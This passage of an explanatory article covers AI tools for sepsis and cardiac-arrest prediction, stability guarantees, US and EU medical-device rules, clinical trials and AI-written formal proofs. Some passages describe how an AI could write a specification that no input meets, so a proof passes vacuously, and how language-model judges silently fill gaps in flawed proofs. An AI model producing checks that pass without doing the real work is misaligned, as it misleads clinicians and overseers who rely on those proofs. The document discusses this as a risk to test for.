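Atrial fibrillation is rarely an immediate emergency. The rhythms that cause cardiac arrest start in the ventricles, and the forecasting benchmark includes none of them. CAMEL had an F1 score of 68 on ventricular rhythms from Penn's intensive care units, against 34 for the best competing model, but that test measured how well it recognised dangerous rhythms that had already begun.

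Penn Today, the university's news service, goes further, describing warnings of arrhythmias or cardiac arrest 10 to 15 minutes ahead. It quotes co-author Rajat Deo, a cardiologist, on promising signs that CAMEL can identify high-risk patients while their heart rhythm still looks normal, but it gives no figures. The next step is to run the model in the background on live patient data, without alerting staff. According to HospiMedica's *AI Tool Predicts In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Minutes in Advance* (2026), that test was still only planned in May 2026.

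Deo's main worry is false alarms, since each one takes a nurse away from somebody else. The project's website, CAMEL-ECG's *Predictive AI for Cardiac Monitoring*, gives a false alarm rate of over 85 percent for current intensive care monitors. The team's target is less than one false alarm per patient every three hours. If the model makes a prediction every minute, that means less than one false alarm in 180 predictions, so it has to be right more than 99.4 percent of the time when nothing is wrong. The website mentions a model from early 2025 that, when set to catch 95 percent of cardiac arrests, correctly ruled out cardiac arrest in only 31 percent of the other cases.

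Even if the team meets its target, a unit with 20 patients could have up to 160 false alarms a day, or one every nine minutes, while true cardiac arrests are rare. The team plans to train on recordings from 10,000 Penn patients, which should help because public datasets mostly contain ten-second or single-lead recordings.

### Could anyone prove that a risk score is steady?

CAREBench and CAMEL both report averages over patients in a test set. A low stability score means that the predicted risk was steady for those patients, but it doesn't limit how far the prediction can jump for the next one. Several techniques that Alur's group has worked on could provide such a limit, though they have drawbacks.

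Using the model's Lipschitz constant to bound the stability score also requires a limit on how fast the input can change, because the constant limits the change in risk per unit of change in the input, while the score measures change per hour. A patient's temperature drifts, but a blood test result arrives all at once, so the record goes from no lactate result to a lactate of 4 in an instant. Tree models such as XGBoost have no finite Lipschitz constant, because their output jumps whenever a measurement crosses a threshold. The largest transformers that network verifiers can handle are also much smaller than Qwen3-32B.

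Multiplicative smoothing avoids most of this because it works with any model. It would average the model's predictions over copies of the record with random measurements hidden. If each measurement stays visible in an eighth of the copies, one new measurement can change the average risk by at most 0.125. But MC-MED has vital signs for every minute, and the limit for ten new pulse readings would be 1.25, which doesn't constrain a risk between 0 and 1. Keeping each measurement in one copy in a hundred would lower that limit to 0.1, but the model would then be working from almost empty records.

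The simplest option is to leave the model unchanged and limit how fast the displayed risk can change. If the displayed risk can move by at most 0.1 every ten minutes, a one-line proof shows that it changes by at most 0.6 per hour for every possible patient. However, this limit can delay alerts. When the model's risk jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, the display takes 30 minutes to reach the alert threshold of 0.5, which is a third of CAREBench's 90-minute window for sepsis. Keoliya and colleagues cite studies that associate each hour of delayed treatment with a 4 to 9 percent increase in deaths.

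Restricting the alert is probably better than restricting the score. A small program could turn the alert on as soon as the risk passes 0.5 and then keep it on for at least 30 minutes. That guarantees at most one new alert per patient every 30 minutes without delaying the first, and a model checker for timed automata could easily verify this limit. But a false reading would also keep the alert on for 30 minutes, which is a nuisance too.

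Keoliya and colleagues already have what they need to get a probabilistic guarantee from conformal prediction. The calibration score for each patient held back from training would be the largest ten-minute jump in that patient's risk. These scores would give a limit that the next patient's largest jump will stay within with 90 percent probability. Unlike the average in CAREBench, the largest jump would identify a patient whose risk is flat all day and then rises sharply once.

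The obstacle is that the next patient has to come from the same population, and a hospital installing the model at a new site can't be sure of that. Adding a few more hospitals to the study helps only a little. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026), which used data from three sites, calculates its prediction intervals with a formula that depends on the number of sites. With three sites, a 95 percent interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, compared with about two when there are many sites. The same study measures stability more practically, by checking whether the decision about a patient at 23 hours is still the same at 24 and 25.

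All of these limits restrict how much the risk score can change, so a model that never changes its score meets them all. Proving that warnings are *correct* would require a model of how an infection develops in a patient, as the pacemaker proofs used a model of the heart, and no existing model is good enough.

### Sepsis alerts in use

Hospitals have used sepsis alerts for years without such proofs. Keoliya and colleagues describe the experience as mixed, and add that many commercial models did well in validation but often failed to generalise to real-world settings.

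TREWS, a machine learning alert, is one of the best-studied systems, and researchers followed it prospectively as hospitals used it. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (2026), a paper on a newer forecasting method, concludes from that work that accuracy on past records, integration into the hospital's routine, and clinicians' responses are separate issues. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an alert identifies 80 percent of sepsis cases, but the doctor has already started antibiotics in half of these, and nobody acts on the alert in time in half of the rest. The alert then changes treatment for only 20 percent of patients with sepsis, although a study of past records would still show that it identifies 80 percent of cases.

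The clinicians who advised Tripathi and colleagues on their review of sepsis treatment pointed out that doctors have usually begun to suspect sepsis by the time a patient reaches intensive care. An alert based on a lactate test that a worried doctor ordered may therefore be accurate without giving the doctor new information.

Comparing systems is also difficult because studies differ in which patients they include, how they define sepsis and how far ahead they predict. The 2019 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a research competition, partly addressed this by scoring every entry's hourly predictions with one formula that rewarded timely alerts and penalised false ones. This score is closer than AUC to measuring what is useful on a ward, but it still evaluates only the alerts, not how staff respond to them. The background test planned for CAMEL would have the same limitation. It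 can show how often the model is right about live patients and how many false alarms it would have raised, but it can't show whether nurses would act on alerts in time, because no alerts are sent.

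## Proofs, clinical trials and medical device rules

Software that warns of sepsis or sets a drug dose can count as a medical device, and its maker then needs official clearance or certification before selling it. US and EU rules neither require nor forbid a formal proof as part of that process, and probably few manufacturers submit one. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that industrial engineers rarely use formal methods, even for medical devices or aircraft, because the proofs take so much effort to write.

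### What US and EU rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes non-binding guidance on what its reviewers expect from manufacturers. A 67-page draft from January 2025 covers the user interface, risks and data of AI-enabled devices throughout their life, from development onwards, and includes examples of the documents to submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the following twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). An earlier FDA list had put it in the second tier.

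The other document concerns models that change after approval. A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, which is impractical if the maker retrains the model every few months. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes in advance the changes and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The agency finalised this guidance in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a further final version from August 2025, which also covers when a change still needs a new application.

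A proof could be useful in such a plan. For example, the maker of the network that sets vancomycin doses could promise to release a retrained version only if a verifier again proves that the drug level stays below the limit. The verifier's answer covers every patient in the stated ranges, and checking each update requires no data from new patients. The FDA would still have to agree, once, that the verifier is checking the right property.

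That agreement involves several separate judgments. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, lists what any proof depends on, and each item suggests a question for a reviewer of the dosing network:

| The proof depends on | A reviewer could ask |
|---|---|
| A property | Does staying below this drug level keep patients safe? |
| A model | Do the equations describe this hospital's patients? |
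| Assumptions | What if the kidneys fail during treatment? |
| Abstractions | Which details did the proof leave out, such as a late dose? |
| A match with the real system | Does the device run the same weights that the verifier checked? |

Answering most of these questions requires a pharmacologist, hospital data or an inspection of the device, rather than a mathematician. The answers are usually collected in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of published examples, treats proofs and test results as separate categories of evidence.

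In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent organisation called a notified body must also review the evidence. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical AI that needs such a review. Makers must manage risks, use suitable training data, provide for human oversight and reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Like the FDA's guidance, the Act lets makers define some later changes in advance. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028.

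When American and European regulators ask for "verification", they mean something broader than a formal proof. A manufacturer can verify software by testing it, reviewing the code and documenting that each requirement was met.

Rules for newer kinds of medical AI are less settled. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Penn is building models for its own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for models that university hospitals build in this way, because they should be neither unregulated nor treated as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the idea. A US senator has drafted a bill that would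 give the FDA new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

### Retrained models and unfamiliar patients

The 2025 workshop at Penn on safe learning-enabled systems also considered health care, where clinical trials and statistical validation traditionally provide the evidence that a treatment is safe and effective. Alur and colleagues report that these methods were designed for structured data with few variables, and often don't suit AI systems trained on large, constantly changing datasets. While a drug trial can compare tablets that stay fixed, a sepsis model may take in hundreds of measurements per patient, and its maker may want to retrain it before the trial ends.

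Repeated retraining also weakens ordinary statistical tests. Suppose a hospital retrains a model 20 times and tests each new version before accepting it, and a useless change has a 5 percent chance of passing. If all 20 changes are useless, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent. The hospital can make the tests stricter, but then each one needs more patients. Workshop participants saw a lack of statistical tools that would allow retraining on new patient data without lowering the standard of evidence.

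They also pointed out that any new patient may differ from those in the training data. A trial with good average results can't show whether the model is suitable for a 90-year-old with two transplanted organs. Conformal margins can't show this either, because their coverage is an average over patients like those in the calibration data. The workshop's report therefore calls for models that can assess, case by case, whether they apply to the patient.

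The report also raises privacy concerns, because an attacker may be able to work out from a model whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Explanations matter too, because the participants considered a model unsafe if it was right for the wrong reasons, and a trial that measures only outcomes would not detect that problem.

### What a trial can measure

Trials can still answer questions that no proof can. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by the usual two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group,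 but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

A verifier could not have produced this result, because no formula defines what a tumour looks like on a mammogram. The trial also tested how the radiologists used the AI, because ignoring correct output or following incorrect output would have affected the detection rate.

The trial tested the network as a black box, however, so its results don't show why the network flagged a particular mammogram. They apply most directly to the version tested and to women like those in Sweden's screening programme. The trial also can't rule out very rare faults. If a particular fault never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, it could still affect up to about one woman in 18,000, at 95 percent confidence.

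Unlike a clinical trial, a proof covers every case in the model, however rare, but it doesn't show whether patients do better.

### How much of the world a proof can cover

Some researchers hope to use proofs for much more than drug levels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm never happens. The paper's co-authors include Seshia, Wing and Abate, who have all written about the difficulty of verifying learned systems.

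Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take a stronger position in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building systems to provably meet human requirements will soon be technically feasible and is the only way to guarantee control over AI with general abilities at or above human level.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the physical world, especially biology, is too complicated to model well enough. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, for instance, a verifier would seem to need a model of the entire human body. He also argues from experience. A proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were remotely practical, people could already name several. The quadrotor proof by Ivanov and colleagues fits this argument well, since it covered only one route in a model without wind.

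One reply called the essay's DNA example a straw man. Omohundro argues for a different use of proofs, in which engineers design a system so that a specified class of attackers provably can't break it, for example by stealing its cryptographic keys. A commenter under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, apparently also Omohundro, argues more generally that engineers should design systems whose safety *can* be verified. He accepts that formal methods have not been widely adopted and that replacing today's technology will be hard, but expects more capable AI to change both the need for proofs and the way they are produced.

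Suppose a DNA synthesiser is meant to make only sequences on an approved list. Proving that its software never makes anything else requires no model of the body, but the proof doesn't help biologists decide which sequences belong on the list. Similarly, suppose an insulin pump has a fixed cap of ten units in four hours. A few lines of code enforce the cap, and a verifier can easily check them, but whether ten units is safe for a particular patient is still a medical question.

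The strength of Dickson's objection therefore depends on the application. It is weakest for a pacemaker, which can force a heartbeat and so needs only a very crude model of the heart. It is much stronger for sepsis, where the outcome depends on the infection, the immune system and the treatment, and nobody has equations that predict all three. Better proof tools would help far more with problems like the pacemaker than with problems like sepsis.

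The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work in this area through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first led. The current plan, by Ammann (2026), starts from the more immediate problem that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while methods for checking that software have not kept up. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* splits the work between long-term research on theory and tools, and teams that apply existing AI to real problems. The programme eventually aims to let AI operate in areas that now need human oversight at every step.

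### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the proofs took the most work. Published projects often needed between three and ten lines of proof for each line of code, and large ones took experts years, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). AI has changed this quickly. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library, far more than any person could review.

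Nobody has to review a language model's proofs if a conventional program checks each step. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls the model in this arrangement a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates". It can propose a hundred broken proofs without doing harm, because the checker rejects them all. As in program synthesis, only the checker has to be reliable.

The checker doesn't test whether the specification is what people wanted. Suppose an AI system has to prove that an insulin program never gives more than ten units when the sensor reading is valid. If the system also writes the definition of "valid", and mistakenly writes one that no reading can meet, the program passes whatever dose it gives, and the proof is correct but useless. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore urges special care when AI writes both specifications and proofs, and recommends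 testing specifications as well as reviewing them. One simple test is to check a deliberately wrong program, such as one that always gives 50 units. If it passes, the specification is too weak.

Specialists had complained about specifications well before AI could write proofs. Mike Dodds, of the formal methods company Galois, titled a 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the related point that a proof connects software to its specification but not the specification to the world.

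Alur and three Penn colleagues studied how well language models judge proofs without a formal checker in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models AI-written proofs of olympiad problems in ordinary mathematical English, which human experts had already graded, and asked whether each proof was correct. They scored each model by *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often it accepts correct proofs and how often it rejects flawed ones. A model that accepts 90 percent of the correct proofs and rejects 80 percent of the flawed ones scores 85 percent.

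The scores ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did about 13 percentage points more often than the large ones. The small models were also less consistent when asked the same question three times. The wording of the instructions affected every model's results. One prompt with instructions for strict step-by-step checking made the models reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by more than a quarter.

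The researchers found two common mistakes. Sometimes a model repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. At other times it identified a gap, supplied an argument to fill it, and accepted the proof as if the argument had already been there. The researchers made use of the second mistake in one effective prompt, which asked the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

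No single prompt caught every error, so Naik and colleagues combined several. Their final version collects 12 verdicts, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and accepts a proof only if at least eight are favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy in judging one set of proofs from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, above both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same set. The method is an inexpensive way to improve a judge, but the result is still far less accurate than a program that checks formal proofs.

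A hospital writes its requirements in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into logic before a formal checker can help. No formal checker can confirm that translation, so a person or a language model has to judge it. The study wasn't about specifications, but a model that fills gaps in a proof without mentioning them may do the same with a vague requirement. If so, the hospital would receive a valid proof of something it never asked for. Comparing several independent translations could expose some of these gaps, but not an ambiguity that every translation resolves in the same wrong way.

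### "Never miss a treatable sepsis case"

Suppose a hospital gives an AI system this sentence and asks for an alert program with a proof. A direct translation, with time in minutes, would be

G((sepsis ∧ treatable) → F<sub>≤30</sub> alert).

A program that keeps the alert on for every patient satisfies this formula. The hospital therefore has to limit false alerts as well, and the two requirements may conflict. Suppose two patients with early sepsis have the same measurements as 100 patients with flu. A program that uses only those measurements must treat all 102 alike, so it either misses two cases of sepsis or raises 100 false alerts. If the hospital permits only 50 false alerts, no such program can meet both requirements. Discovering this before anyone builds the system would be valuable, but the hospital could then no longer require that the program never miss a case.

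Sepsis also needs a definition that a computer can check. CAREBench's definition includes about three days of antibiotics, so nobody can apply it when the alert is due. A program could also satisfy the specification while missing every patient whose sepsis no doctor recognised.

"Treatable" is harder still, because it refers to what would have happened if treatment had started earlier, which no medical record contains. The hospital could instead require an alert at least an hour before the patient's blood pressure collapses, but some patients recover after later treatment and others die despite earlier treatment.

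A narrower requirement avoids these problems:

G((lactate ≥ 4 ∧ pressure < 90) → F<sub>≤5</sub> alert).

An ordinary line of code can raise this alert whatever the neural network predicts, so the proof doesn't need to involve the network. An AI system could probably write both the code and the proof in seconds. The code would be a worthwhile safeguard if the network failed to flag an obvious case. But a doctor who sees a lactate of 4 and a blood pressure of 85 will usually already suspect sepsis. The hospital wants a predictive model mainly for patients whose measurements are less clear, and this proof doesn't cover them.

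Only a trial could show whether the alerts help those patients, and it would have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of patients with sepsis die, and the hospital hopes that alerts will reduce this to 18 percent. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average death rate, here 0.19, and d is the difference to detect, 0.02. The answer is about 6,200 patients with sepsis in each group. If 3.6 percent of visits lead to sepsis, as in CAREBench's data, each group needs about 170,000 visits, more than three times as many as there were women in each group of the mammography trial. If the maker retrained the model halfway through, the result would be an average over two different models.
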